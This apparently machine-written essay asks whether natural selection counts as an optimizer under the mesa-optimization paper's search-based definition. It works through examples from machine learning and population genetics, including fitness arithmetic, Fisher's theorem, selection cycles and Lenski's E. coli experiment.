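# Is natural selection an optimizer if an optimizer must search with an explicitly represented objective?

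## What does the definition require, and what is natural selection?

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often call it an optimizer. *Mesa-Optimization*, a reference page by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom on an AI safety research forum, states that natural selection is an optimization process and names Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) as the primary work on the subject. That paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defines an optimizer as a system that searches for things that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A few pages later, it suggests thinking of evolution as an optimizer, although nothing in a population of plants or bacteria obviously represents the standard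 by which some variants last and others vanish. Either natural selection meets the definition in some way that is hard to see, or the paper uses the word more loosely the second time.

### The wording of the definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer twice. In the introduction, it is a system "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that assigns each candidate a score, as total travel time does for routes between two towns. The glossary at the end describes the search and the candidates in almost the same way, but refers to "some internally-represented objective function" instead of an explicitly represented one.

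The glossary's word "internally" requires the objective to be represented inside the system. The introduction's word "explicitly" also requires a distinct part of the system to represent the objective, so that an engineer could in principle read or change it there. A system whose preferences were scattered throughout it, with no part representing them, might meet the glossary's definition but not the introduction's. Both definitions are search-based, and the stricter wording makes natural selection a hard case.

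A car's route planner passes even the strict version, and it helps in separating the four conditions that the definition packs into one sentence.

The definition requires a bounded system, because the search and the objective must both be inside it. For the route planner, the boundary is the device. The definition contains no rule for drawing the boundary in harder cases, and where it is drawn can determine whether something counts as an optimizer. For example, a pocket calculator has no objective, but a calculator together with a person using it to find the cheapest mortgage does.

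The definition also requires a space of candidates to search. The route planner's candidates are routes. For learning programs, Hubinger and colleagues treat the possible settings of a neural network's internal numbers as the candidates. No computer could list all of those settings, so the candidates don't need to be written down in advance.

The system must then search that space for candidates that score high. They don't have to score highest, so a search that stops at a decent answer still qualifies. The search also doesn't have to compare many candidates at once. Hubinger and colleagues accept local hill-climbing, in which a program holds one candidate and keeps making small changes that improve it. But the phrase "looking for" does seem to require that the scores guide the process, so that good candidates turn up because they are good and not by luck.

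The last requirement is an explicitly represented objective. In the route planner, a few lines of code add up minutes. If a programmer replaces minutes with kilometres, the same search will produce different routes. Whether the objective can be changed this way, without changing the search, is a fair practical test of whether the system represents it separately.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that without one, it is hard to tell whether a given neural network is an optimizer.

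### Structure and behaviour

All four conditions concern how a system works. Hubinger and colleagues state the general principle that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically carries out, and not on its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. Less obviously, an image classifier generally does no optimizing when it labels a picture, even though its training optimized it for low error.

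Programs with different structures can behave identically. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. A program that follows such rules could play the same games as one that compares every possible continuation and picks the move with the best guaranteed result, but only the second program is an optimizer.

Behaviour is also a poor guide because every system maximizes something if the observer may choose the objective afterwards. If a brick scores 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else, it gets a perfect score. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve its "behavioral objective", and they allow that arguably even bricks have one. Knowing the objective is neither interesting nor useful in such cases.

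Eyes and wings are evidence that some process produced organisms well fitted to their surroundings. Under this definition, they are not evidence that the process contained a search or a represented objective. Establishing that requires examining the mechanism of evolution.

### Optimizers that produce optimizers

The paper's main cases come from machine learning, where a training program adjusts a neural network's internal numbers (parameters) until the network does its task well. A loss function is such a program's objective function, written so that lower values are better. For a network that sorts photographs of dogs and cats, the loss could be the sum of the squared differences between the correct labels and the network's answers over all the photographs. This is the least-squares approach, which Hanada (2026) teaches first in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. Stochastic gradient descent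 (SGD) repeatedly draws a small random sample of the data and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that sample. Hanada compares the basic method to finding low ground in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it.

Hubinger and colleagues call a training process of this kind a base optimizer, meaning an optimizer that searches through algorithms. It chooses between them by a criterion called the base objective. Sometimes the algorithm it finds is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). The mesa-optimizer's own objective is the mesa-objective. This is whatever objective training happened to find that led to good performance, not one a programmer wrote, so it can differ from the base objective.

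A network that plays Sokoban illustrates these terms. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can never pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and numerical reward) without being programmed to plan. They found that certain groups of the network's internal values, which they call path channels, mark the squares along which a box is going to move. The network extends these marks forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and erases stretches that run into obstacles. When two routes compete, the more strongly marked one suppresses the other.

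To test whether the agent relies on the marks, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 remaining channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped 37 path channels picked at random, and the solve rate still dropped by 41.3%. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports related signs of an internal search that evaluates plans. For example, the agent forms plans even in levels where its own figure is missing, and in levels where new walls appear partway through and block the obvious route.

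In this case the training process is the base optimizer, and the base objective is the expected reward, which includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step. The network is the mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues locate its mesa-objective in the values it assigns to stretches of path, and these values do not depend on a plan's length. The network still tends to pick shorter routes because the marks spread only a few squares at a time, so a short route connects first.

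That preference for short routes shows how the two wordings of the definition differ. The preference is inside the network, but no separate quantity in the network represents it. It is less certain whether the path values count as an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have shown that mesa-optimizers of this planning kind exist, but they also write, more cautiously, that the path values bear similarities to a value function (a score for how good an action is in a given situation). Someone who reads "explicitly" strictly could still deny that the path values qualify.

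A base optimizer is by definition an optimizer, so evolution must meet the same four conditions as a route planner to count as one. The paper's main text, however, explains "base objective" more loosely, as whatever criterion the base optimizer uses to choose between systems. A process can have a selection criterion, in the sense that something in fact determines which candidates stay, without anything representing that criterion.

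### How natural selection works

One of Darwin's examples was a population of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more offspring, and the offspring tend to have long legs too. Over many generations long legs become common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, biologists and philosophers use the term "natural selection" in two ways. In the narrow sense it covers only the sorting step, in which some variants reproduce more than others. In the wide sense it covers the whole cycle of variation, sorting and inheritance. The comparison with optimizers concerns the whole cycle, because sorting alone only thins out existing variants.

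Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, suggests that the most commonly cited summary of the process is the one by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
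3. Heritability: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin reworded these conditions more than once. In 1978 he required heritable traits, where he had earlier required heritable fitness. In a 1985 version, which appears in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he presented the three conditions as both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. That is probably too strong, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Godfrey-Smith with counterexamples to both necessity and sufficiency. A population will change if one variant breeds twice as fast as another, even if both leave the same average number of offspring. A population can also meet all three conditions without changing, because selection keeps several variants in balance. Still, the conditions describe the ordinary case well, which is enough for asking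 whether natural selection is an optimizer.

Variants first arise through mutation. *The evolution of personality disorders* describes mutations as random copying errors in genetic material, most of them harmful or at best irrelevant. "Random" here means that errors do not arise because the organism would benefit from them, not that every error is equally likely. In sexual species, reproduction then shuffles existing variants into new combinations.

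Many different hazards remove variants from a population. Any population, even one of slow-breeding elephants, would grow without limit if nothing checked it, but something always does, whether a shortage of food or nesting sites, predators, disease or bad weather. Many individuals die before they mature, and others survive but find no mate. Darwin called all this the struggle for existence. The hazards vary by place and year, and a trait that helps against one may be useless against another.

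Biologists use fitness to measure a variant's expected contribution to later generations, which depends on the environment as well as the variant. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) reviews the measures in use. Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring over one full life cycle. Relative fitness compares a variant with a reference type whose fitness the modeller sets to 1. The Malthusian parameter is the rate at which a lineage grows per unit of time.

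These measures can disagree. In an example from Smith and colleagues, an organism gives birth at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and dies at a rate of 0.1. It leaves two offspring in an average lifetime, and its lineage grows at a rate of 0.1. If both rates double, the organism still leaves two offspring, but its lineage grows twice as fast. Inclusive genetic fitness, the measure that Hubinger and colleagues mention for evolution, also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

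### One generation, worked through

The arithmetic of selection is easiest to follow with two types that reproduce without sex. Call them A and B, and suppose that each makes up half of a large population. A has fitness 1.1 and B has fitness 1.0. Every offspring is an exact copy of its parent, and all parents die after breeding. The rule for the next generation, which Smith and colleagues give for asexual types, is

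new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness.

Mean fitness is the average fitness of the two types, weighted by their shares of the population, which is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.05. The new share of A is therefore 0.5 × 1.1 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.524, and B's share falls to about 0.476. Counting offspring gives the same result. If there are 1,000 parents of each type, the A parents leave 1,100 offspring and the B parents leave 1,000, so A makes up 1,100 of 2,100, or about 52.4%.

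The small shift of 2.4 percentage points accumulates because the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.1 in every generation. A makes up about 72% of the population after ten generations and more than 99% after fifty.

This example meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and removing any one of them stops the change. If there were only one type, its share could not change. If the two types had equal fitness, their shares would stay at one half. If a coin toss decided each newborn's type regardless of its parent's type, the A parents would still leave more offspring, but the next generation would again be half A and half B.

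The example leaves out chance. In a finite population, shares also change because some individuals die or breed for reasons unconnected with their type. Biologists call this genetic drift, and it matters most when a variant is new and rare. Smith and colleagues cite J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that, under simple assumptions, a single new mutant with a small fitness advantage *s* escapes extinction with a probability of only about 2*s*. Type A, with an advantage of 0.1, would have roughly one chance in five. A fitter type that starts as a single mutant therefore usually disappears, and it takes over in the long run only because mutation can produce it again.

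That is the process which the search-based definition has to classify. Its four conditions become four questions about natural selection:

1. Is there a bounded system that does the optimizing, and does it consist of the population alone or of the population together with its surroundings?
2. Do the variants that mutation supplies, or could supply, form a space of candidates?
3. Does anything search that space for high scorers, and is there a rule that gives the scores?
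4. Does a distinct part of the system stand for that rule, or do numbers like 1.1 and 1.0 exist only in the biologist's notebook?

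## Is natural selection a search through candidates?

For natural selection, the most obvious candidates are genotypes, the complete sets of genetic instructions that organisms carry. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett pictures all possible genotypes as an enormous library, the Library of Mendel. In her *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls this her favourite of the book's thought experiments because it conveys how vast the space is and how evolution traces paths through it.

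DNA has four chemical letters, so a stretch of only 133 letters has about 10^80 possible sequences, roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. No population could produce more than a tiny fraction of these sequences. But mutation mostly produces near neighbours of existing sequences, and a gene of 1,000 letters has only 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, since each letter can change into three others.

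Sexual reproduction makes it harder to say what the candidates are. A sexual animal passes on half of its genes, mixed with half of its partner's, so even an excellent genotype disappears when the animal dies, and only the separate gene variants last. In his review of Dennett's book in The New York Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith describes a gene's-eye view of evolution, on which genes are the replicators that matter. On that view, whole organisms are tested, but genes are the candidates that are kept or lost. Natural selection has a space of candidates whether they are genotypes or genes.

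### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described trial and error in general terms as "blind variation and selective retention". It has three parts: a mechanism that introduces variation, a consistent process of selection, and a mechanism that preserves and reproduces the selected variations. Campbell thought the scheme covered creative thought as well as evolution.

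By "blind" he meant that variations arise independently of the conditions they will face, that a correct trial is no more likely to come up at one moment than at another, and that a new trial does not correct the last one by using the direction of its error. Someone tuning a guitar isn't working blindly in this sense, because a flat note tells the player to tighten the string. Mutation and recombination are blind, since a wolf that fails to catch deer does not thereby have longer-legged pups. (Stochastic gradient descent does use the direction of its error, and a reader commenting on *Optimisation* (2026), an essay about selection and prediction, doubts that it has a pool of candidates at all.)

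Retention matters as much as variation. The geneticist H. Allen Orr, in a dispute with Dennett, pointed out that evolution would soon stop if inheritance blended the parents' material like paint. If offspring were always the exact average of their parents, and an unusual animal and its descendants mated with ordinary ones, the difference would halve in each generation, and less than a thousandth would remain after ten. This doesn't happen with genes because a parent passes on a given variant whole or not at all. Dennett (1996), in *One Fan's Pratfalls*, replied that blending is a fault in the code, not in the material that carries it, and would ruin evolution in a computer too.

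A process can be "looking for" good candidates, as the search-based definition requires, even if its variation is blind, because test results can determine which variants it keeps. Imagine a machine with twenty switches that runs a little faster for each switch in the right position. Someone who keeps setting all twenty at random will need about a million tries on average to get them all right. Someone who starts with half of them wrong, flips one randomly chosen switch at a time, and undoes the flip whenever the machine slows down will need about sixty. Both people guess blindly, but the second succeeds much sooner because each attempt builds on earlier successes. The search is easier in this example than in natural selection, because every switch helps by itself and the test is always accurate.

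*Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search* (2012), a chapter in a volume on search in minds and animals, uses the word more narrowly. It holds that search begins only when an animal starts seeking a goal, and that the goal is the behaviour's function, meaning what natural selection adapted the behaviour to do. This usage fits a foraging bird, but natural selection did not itself evolve by natural selection to perform a function, so on this usage it could never be a search. The usage also seems too narrow for the definition under discussion, because Hubinger and colleagues count training programs as searchers, and those have no function in the biological sense either.

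### Natural selection as an algorithm

Dennett's claim that natural selection is an algorithm may not settle whether it searches through candidates. By an algorithm he means a formal process that works the same way whatever material carries it out, as long division does on paper or in a computer. Each step is simple enough to need no intelligence, and the process always does whatever it does if the steps are carried out correctly. He thinks Darwin discovered a large class of such processes, not a single one. *Evolution as Algorithm*, a short paper from the same year, describes the process as joining randomness to selection and as "ultimately bereft of intelligence".

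This claim is compatible with chance. People doing long division may guess the next digit at random, then check and adjust it, and the method still works. A method with random steps can also guarantee tendencies, and Dennett thinks evolution's guarantees are mostly of this kind.

However, Dennett's notion of an algorithm is too broad to establish that natural selection is a search. He allows that surf sorting the sand on a beach by size, or sun baking cracks into clay, may be worth treating as an algorithm, and he also counts procedures that reliably put words in the wrong order. The surf does sort the sand, but it never produces new grains that resemble the ones it has kept, so the sorting cannot build on earlier results the way it does with the twenty switches.

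Richard Watson, of the University of Southampton, argues that biologists may know a mechanism of evolution without knowing which algorithm uses it. He compares this to sorting programs that work only by comparing two items and swapping them. A program that compares only neighbours and one that starts with distant items can both use that operation, yet differ greatly in speed. This is a good reason for caution about how well evolution searches, but it matters less for whether evolution searches at all, because even the slower program sorts the items.

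### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) offers a more demanding test. Demski wrote the essay in response to Hubinger and colleagues, and thinks that people use "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again, while a control process has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, must use its sensors to steer toward a target on its only flight. Demski reads the search-based definition as covering selection but not control, so natural selection would fail the search condition if it were a form of control.

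Demski calls natural selection "obviously a selection process". Two commenters disagreed with this. One checked natural selection against Demski's list of features and found that it failed most of them. The other thought it had most of the features of a control process, because it can't go back, can't reach most of the search space, and produces no final result separate from the process itself. Demski's features are different enough that each should be judged separately.

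A typical selection process can try any candidate directly, but natural selection can't, because new genotypes come from small changes to existing ones. Demski partly answers this by saying that a local search merely restricts itself to a short list while the other options remain available. That is true of a computer program, which a programmer can restart from anywhere, but not of a population. A population can't reach a better genotype if every route to it passes through organisms that die young, and an extinct genotype isn't stored for later use. Still, a simple hill-climbing program also moves in small steps and keeps no record of where it has been, and Hubinger and colleagues accept hill-climbing as search. Natural selection therefore lacks direct access to every candidate, as Demski words it, but so do some processes that nearly everyone calls searches.

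Natural selection gets direct feedback. A wolf that starves has actually failed, rather than being predicted to fail. The second reader correctly objects that this feedback is far from perfect, but Demski doesn't require perfect feedback. Stochastic gradient descent scores candidates on samples of data, and chess programs judge moves by rough estimates, yet Demski places both firmly among selection processes. Perfect feedback isn't enough to make something a selection process either, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

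It is harder to defend natural selection on whether earlier choices change later scores. In Demski's standard case they don't, and a candidate is as good on the thousandth try as on the first. In nature, the winners of earlier rounds make up much of the environment for later ones. A prey animal with a rare colour may survive because predators have learned to spot the common one, and this advantage shrinks as the colour spreads. *Optimisation* gives the example of flowers evolving together with their pollinators. Dennett describes the extreme case as a tournament with tennis in the first round, chess in the second, golf in the third and billiards in the fourth, whose winner need not be especially good at any of them. Selection needs some stability in its conditions to produce good designs, and it often has enough, but constant scores are at best an approximation. (Whether any single function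 rises when the scores keep shifting is a further problem.)

The last feature is that only the final output matters. A programmer may let a training run go through millions of useless networks to get one good one at the end. Evolution has no final output, and each generation has to survive, so a lineage cannot go through a thousand generations of badly designed intermediate forms to reach an excellent one. Demski concedes this point when considering whether to define selection as optimization in which only the end result matters, and rejects that definition because evolution is a selection process in which every step matters.

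So natural selection has direct feedback and, like ordinary local searches, is restricted to small steps. It lacks constant scores and a final output, but I don't think this matters much, because the definition of an optimizer requires neither. Programs that learn a game by playing against copies of themselves also lack constant scores, since their opponents improve along with them, and it would be strange to say that this stops them from searching. Whether only the final output matters depends largely on what someone wants from a process, while Hubinger and colleagues say that being an optimizer depends on internal structure.

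Much of the disagreement also disappears once it is clear whether we are describing a single generation or a species' whole history. Within a generation, thousands or millions of variants live side by side and some leave more offspring than others, which is what selection requires. Over its whole history, a species, like the missile, follows one path that it can't retrace. Near the end of the essay, Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a process rather than two kinds of process, and one of the 2019 paper's authors agreed in the comments. The search condition calls for the description within a generation, because that is where the candidates compete.

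### Testing organisms instead of plans

A route planner compares descriptions of routes by adding up travel times from a map, so it can reject a route without driving it. Natural selection instead tests actual organisms. A genome does contain something like instructions for building an organism, but it gets no score until an organism grows from it and lives or dies.

This means that natural selection cannot eliminate a bad variant until its bearers do badly, whereas the route planner can follow a bad route to its end in a fraction of a second without any traveller getting lost. This also rules out foresight. Maynard Smith, for example, notes that sex speeds up evolution but insists that it cannot have arisen for that reason, because natural selection does not look ahead. *Optimisation* contrasts a hacker who finds a way into a secure system with bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic.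 The hacker can predict what will work, but the bacteria don't need to, because the resistant ones survive.

If "internally searching" requires candidates that exist only as descriptions, the definition could exclude learning algorithms, the central example in Hubinger and colleagues' paper. The paper says that learning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible parameters. Such an algorithm typically sets a network's parameters to particular values and runs the network to find its loss. It tests the network itself and not a description of one, even if the data stand in for the outside world. However, the definition's examples, such as plans and strategies, do suggest things that a system might consider before it acts.

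"Internally" more plausibly refers to where the search takes place, which raises a separate difficulty for natural selection. Mutation and inheritance happen inside organisms, but many of the tests, such as cold winters, parasites and food shortages, come from outside the population. An essential part of the search is therefore external unless the system includes the population's surroundings. Including them is the more charitable choice and seems reasonable, but anyone who includes them here must also include them when asking where the objective is.

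### How often good variants disappear

The strongest reason to doubt that natural selection searches through candidates is that it usually loses good ones. By Haldane's approximation of 2*s*, a new mutation with an advantage *s* of 1% in a large population has about a 2% chance of spreading, so about 98% of such mutations disappear.

The approximation comes from a short argument. Suppose that each carrier leaves a random number of offspring with an average of 1 + *s*, following the Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of many independent, individually unlikely events). Let *p* be the chance that a carrier's line lasts. Each offspring has the same chance *p* of founding a lasting line, so the number of offspring that do so also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of (1 + *s*)*p*. The original line dies out only if that number is zero, so

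1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*).

When *s* and *p* are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − *p* − *sp* + *p*²/2. The equation then reduces to *sp* = *p*²/2, which gives *p* = 2*s*. For *s* = 0.01, this approximation gives 2%, close to the 1.97% found by solving the original equation numerically.

Most of the losses come early. A carrier with an average of 1.01 offspring has a 36.4% chance of leaving none, compared with 36.8% for an ordinary individual. After ten generations, about 83% of the lines have died out.

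But a search can lose most of the good candidates it finds, as long as it keeps good ones more often than bad ones. Natural selection does this by a wide margin. In an asexual population of a million, a new mutation that doesn't affect survival or reproduction has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over. The mutation with a 1% advantage is about 20,000 times as likely to do so, and one with a 1% disadvantage practically never does.

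Helpful mutations that are lost can arise again, which makes up for some of the waste. Suppose a helpful mutation appears once in every hundred million times a gene is copied. A bacterial population that produces a hundred million cells per generation will get it about once a generation, and since one in fifty spreads, the average wait is about fifty generations. A population of 10,000 large animals, each with two copies of the gene, will get the mutation about once in 5,000 generations and will wait about 250,000 generations for one that spreads. The search works the same way in both populations but takes thousands of times as many generations in the animals.

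Computer scientists also count a process as a search if it sometimes accepts a worse candidate on purpose. Simulated annealing, Demski's typical selection process, does this to avoid getting stuck, and two runs can end in different places. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution would also turn out differently if it ran again from the start. Mitchell sees no conflict between this and Dennett's view of evolution as an algorithm, and it doesn't conflict with calling evolution a search either.

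Dennett's comparison with tournaments helps to show which evolutionary changes would count as results of a search. If 1,024 people enter a knockout coin-tossing contest, one of them is certain to win ten tosses in a row, but the winner has no skill that would help in an eleventh. A tennis tournament on bumpy courts also involves a lot of luck, yet better players still tend to reach the later rounds. Genetic drift is like the coin-tossing. Among variants that make no difference to survival, one will eventually take over, but not because it is better than the others. Orr wrote that most evolution at the molecular level comes from drift rather than natural selection, and Dennett replied that this has little bearing on how organisms come to have complex, useful features. If Orr is right, most changes in DNA do not result from a search, even if features such as eyes and wings do.

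Selection is closer to coin tossing in small populations. Motoo Kimura's 1962 formula extends Haldane's calculation to populations of any size. In an asexual population of ten, it gives a mutation with a 1% advantage a 10.9% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for one that makes no difference and 9.1% for one with a 1% disadvantage. Mutation, inheritance and death work as they do in a population of a million, but there is almost no search among variants that differ this little.

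## Is there an objective function that natural selection follows?

Natural selection can represent an objective only if it has one, and fitness is the obvious candidate. According to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, ecologists routinely assume that natural selection maximizes fitness and use this assumption to predict how animals will behave. Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify it.

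In the example of types A and B, the ecologists' assumption works well. Mean fitness starts at 1.05. After one generation A's share is about 0.524, so mean fitness is 0.524 × 1.1 + 0.476 × 1.0, or about 1.0524. It keeps rising as A spreads and approaches 1.1 as B disappears.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a theorem that relates the rate at which mean fitness rises to the variance in fitness, which is the average squared distance of individuals' fitness from the mean. Types A and B each lie 0.05 from the mean of 1.05, so the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. Dividing this by mean fitness gives about 0.0024, which is the rise from 1.05 to 1.0524.

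The same relation holds for any number of asexual types whose fitnesses stay fixed. If *p* is a type's share, *w* its fitness and *m* the mean fitness, then the type's share in the next generation is *pw*/*m*. The new mean fitness is the sum of (*pw*/*m*) × *w* over all types, which is the average of *w*² divided by *m*. Subtracting the old mean gives

change in mean fitness = (average of *w*² − *m*²) ÷ *m* = variance ÷ *m*.

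Variance can't be negative, so mean fitness can't fall, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit. Under these conditions, natural selection climbs a fixed function.

Fisher wanted a result for sexual species too, where offspring don't copy either parent. He therefore gave each gene variant an average effect on fitness, using the straight line that best fits individuals' fitness to the number of copies they carry. The variance in fitness that this line predicts is the additive genetic variance. By Fisher's theorem, if the gene variants changed in frequency while their average effects stayed the same, mean fitness would change by an amount equal to the additive genetic variance, divided by mean fitness when generations don't overlap. For decades biologists read the theorem as a claim about the total change in mean fitness, which made it look false. In 1972 George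 Price worked out the narrower reading, under which the theorem is exactly true for almost any population.

*The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) gives an example in which the partial and total changes in mean fitness differ. Plants with two copies of a helpful gene variant have a fitness of 1.2, those with one copy 1.0, and those with none 0.9. The three groups make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population, so mean fitness is 1. Fisher's partial change is 0.0114. The total change is 0.0074 if the plants mate at random and 0.0220 if each plant fertilizes itself.

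The parents and their numbers of offspring are the same in both cases, but mating combines the gene variants differently. With self-fertilization, some offspring of one-copy plants become two-copy and no-copy plants in equal numbers, and the average of those two types' fitnesses, 1.2 and 0.9, is higher than the one-copy fitness of 1.0. Grafen argues that natural selection doesn't cause this extra change, because the same mating pattern could change a population's average height even if every plant were equally fit. That seems right, and if mating patterns were the only complication, Fisher's partial change would be a good measure of what selection does.

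### Fitness that depends on the rest of the population

However, natural selection can lower mean fitness by itself. Suppose asexual animals meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cooperate or defect. Two cooperators leave three offspring each, and two defectors leave one each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves five offspring and the cooperator none.

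If 90% of the animals are cooperators, a cooperator leaves 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring on average. A defector leaves 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, and mean fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. The cooperators' share therefore falls to 2.43 ÷ 2.89, or about 84%. Both types now meet more defectors, so a cooperator's average falls to 2.52 and a defector's to 4.36. Mean fitness falls to about 2.82.

Mean fitness continues to fall in every later generation. After eight generations, fewer than 1% of the animals cooperate and mean fitness is about 1.02. It ends at 1, the lowest value any mixture of the two types could have. Mutation, chance and bad weather play no part in this decline.

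Forests may be a real example of the same thing. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their light, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit.

Fisher's theorem still holds in the prisoner's dilemma. The variance in fitness is 0.325, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 2.89 gives a partial change of +0.11. This is how much mean fitness would rise if cooperators and defectors kept their old averages of 2.7 and 4.6. But the spread of defectors lowers both averages, which subtracts 0.19, so mean fitness falls by about 0.07 overall. In *Fitness maximization*, a shorter companion paper, Birch compares this to pushing a population uphill with one hand while reshaping the landscape with the other.

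Grafen and Birch disagree about whether the reshaping of fitness values is part of natural selection. Grafen says it isn't, because selection works without foresight and the new values arise only after it has acted. Birch replies that selection often causes the new values by changing gene frequencies, so a measure that leaves them out misses part of what selection does. He considers restricting the claim to selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the frequencies of other genes. But selection changes those frequencies whenever it acts, so in the difficult cases the restricted claim would never apply.

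Birch and Grafen agree about the arithmetic, and Birch seems to be right about what selection causes. But Grafen's version is useful for finding an objective. In each generation, a rule gives every type a score, and selection improves the population as measured by that rule. The rule may change from one generation to the next.

In the hawk–dove game, which behaviour leaves more offspring depends on how common each one is. Hawks fight over food, and doves share it or retreat. In Grafen's version, every animal starts with 5 offspring, getting the food adds 2.5, and losing a fight subtracts 5. When 10% of the animals are hawks, a hawk leaves about 7.1 offspring and a dove about 6.1. When 90% are hawks, a hawk leaves about 4.1 and a dove about 5.1, although the food, the animals' strength and the rules haven't changed. Selection brings the population to half hawks and half doves, where both leave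 5.625 offspring on average, even though animals in a population of only doves would average 6.25.

Another problem with mean fitness as an objective is that it can't stay high in nature. As Smith and colleagues point out, high absolute fitness makes a population denser, and the crowding lowers fitness. Grafen also runs his examples with a fixed population size. Mean fitness, the average number of surviving offspring, is then exactly 1 in every generation, even though the helpful gene variant spreads just as it did before.

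### Selection that goes in circles

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of getting mates. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow males look like females and sneak into other males' territories to mate. Orange males can take females from blue males, yellow males can get past orange males whose territories are too large to watch closely, and blue males are good at keeping yellow males out.

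Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that the three colours rose and fell in the field over six years, with blue doing well first, then orange, then yellow, then blue again. Each colour could spread when the colour it beats was common, and its spread then helped the colour that beats it. Some bacteria seem to replace each other in a similar way. A strain that makes a toxin kills sensitive bacteria, a resistant strain outgrows the toxin-making strain because making the toxin slows growth, and sensitive bacteria then outgrow the resistant strain because resistance also slows growth.

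Cycles like these are a problem for the idea that natural selection climbs a single function. A process that follows a function's gradient, the direction in which the function rises fastest, reaches a higher value with every small step. It can't return to its starting point, because a fixed function can't have a higher value there than it had before. So if selection alone can take a population around a cycle, it isn't following the gradient of mean fitness or of any other fixed function of the population's make-up.

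The argument has limits. A population might go back and forth because harsh and mild winters alternate, in which case a function that included the weather could describe what selection favours each year. Step size also matters, since even an ordinary hill-climbing program can jump back and forth across a peak if its steps are too long. Chance and changing weather also affect real lizards, so six years of field data can't prove that selection alone would bring a population back to exactly the same place.

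A simple model avoids these complications. Suppose that a lizard scores 2 against the colour it beats, 1 against its own colour and 0 against the colour that beats it. If 60% of males are orange, 30% blue and 10% yellow, the average scores are 1.2 for orange, 0.5 for blue and 1.3 for yellow. Yellow grows fastest, but the mean score is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1. The mean is 1 whatever the shares, because the two lizards' scores in any contest add up to 2. Selection therefore keeps changing the population without changing its mean fitness.

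The best-known evidence on the other side comes from an experiment Richard Lenski started in 1988. He founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor and gave them a small amount of sugar. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold. That takes between six and seven doublings, so the bacteria go through more than 2,000 generations a year. Lenski's group also froze samples along the way, so the researchers can thaw the ancestor, put it in a flask with its descendants, and compare how fast the two grow.

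Measured this way, with the ancestor's fitness set to 1, the average reached roughly 1.5 after 10,000 generations and 1.7 after 50,000. The gains shrank but didn't stop. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found that a curve with no upper limit fitted the measurements better than one that levelled off.

This is about as close as a real population gets to the example of types A and B. The bacteria reproduce without sex, their food and temperature stay the same, and the ancestor is a fixed standard of comparison. Even so, in several of the flasks two lineages coexisted for thousands of generations, apparently because each did better when it was rare. The experiment is good evidence that natural selection can climb something like a fixed function for a very long time, but it doesn't show that selection does so where no one keeps the conditions constant.

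### Birch's four claims and Grafen's defence

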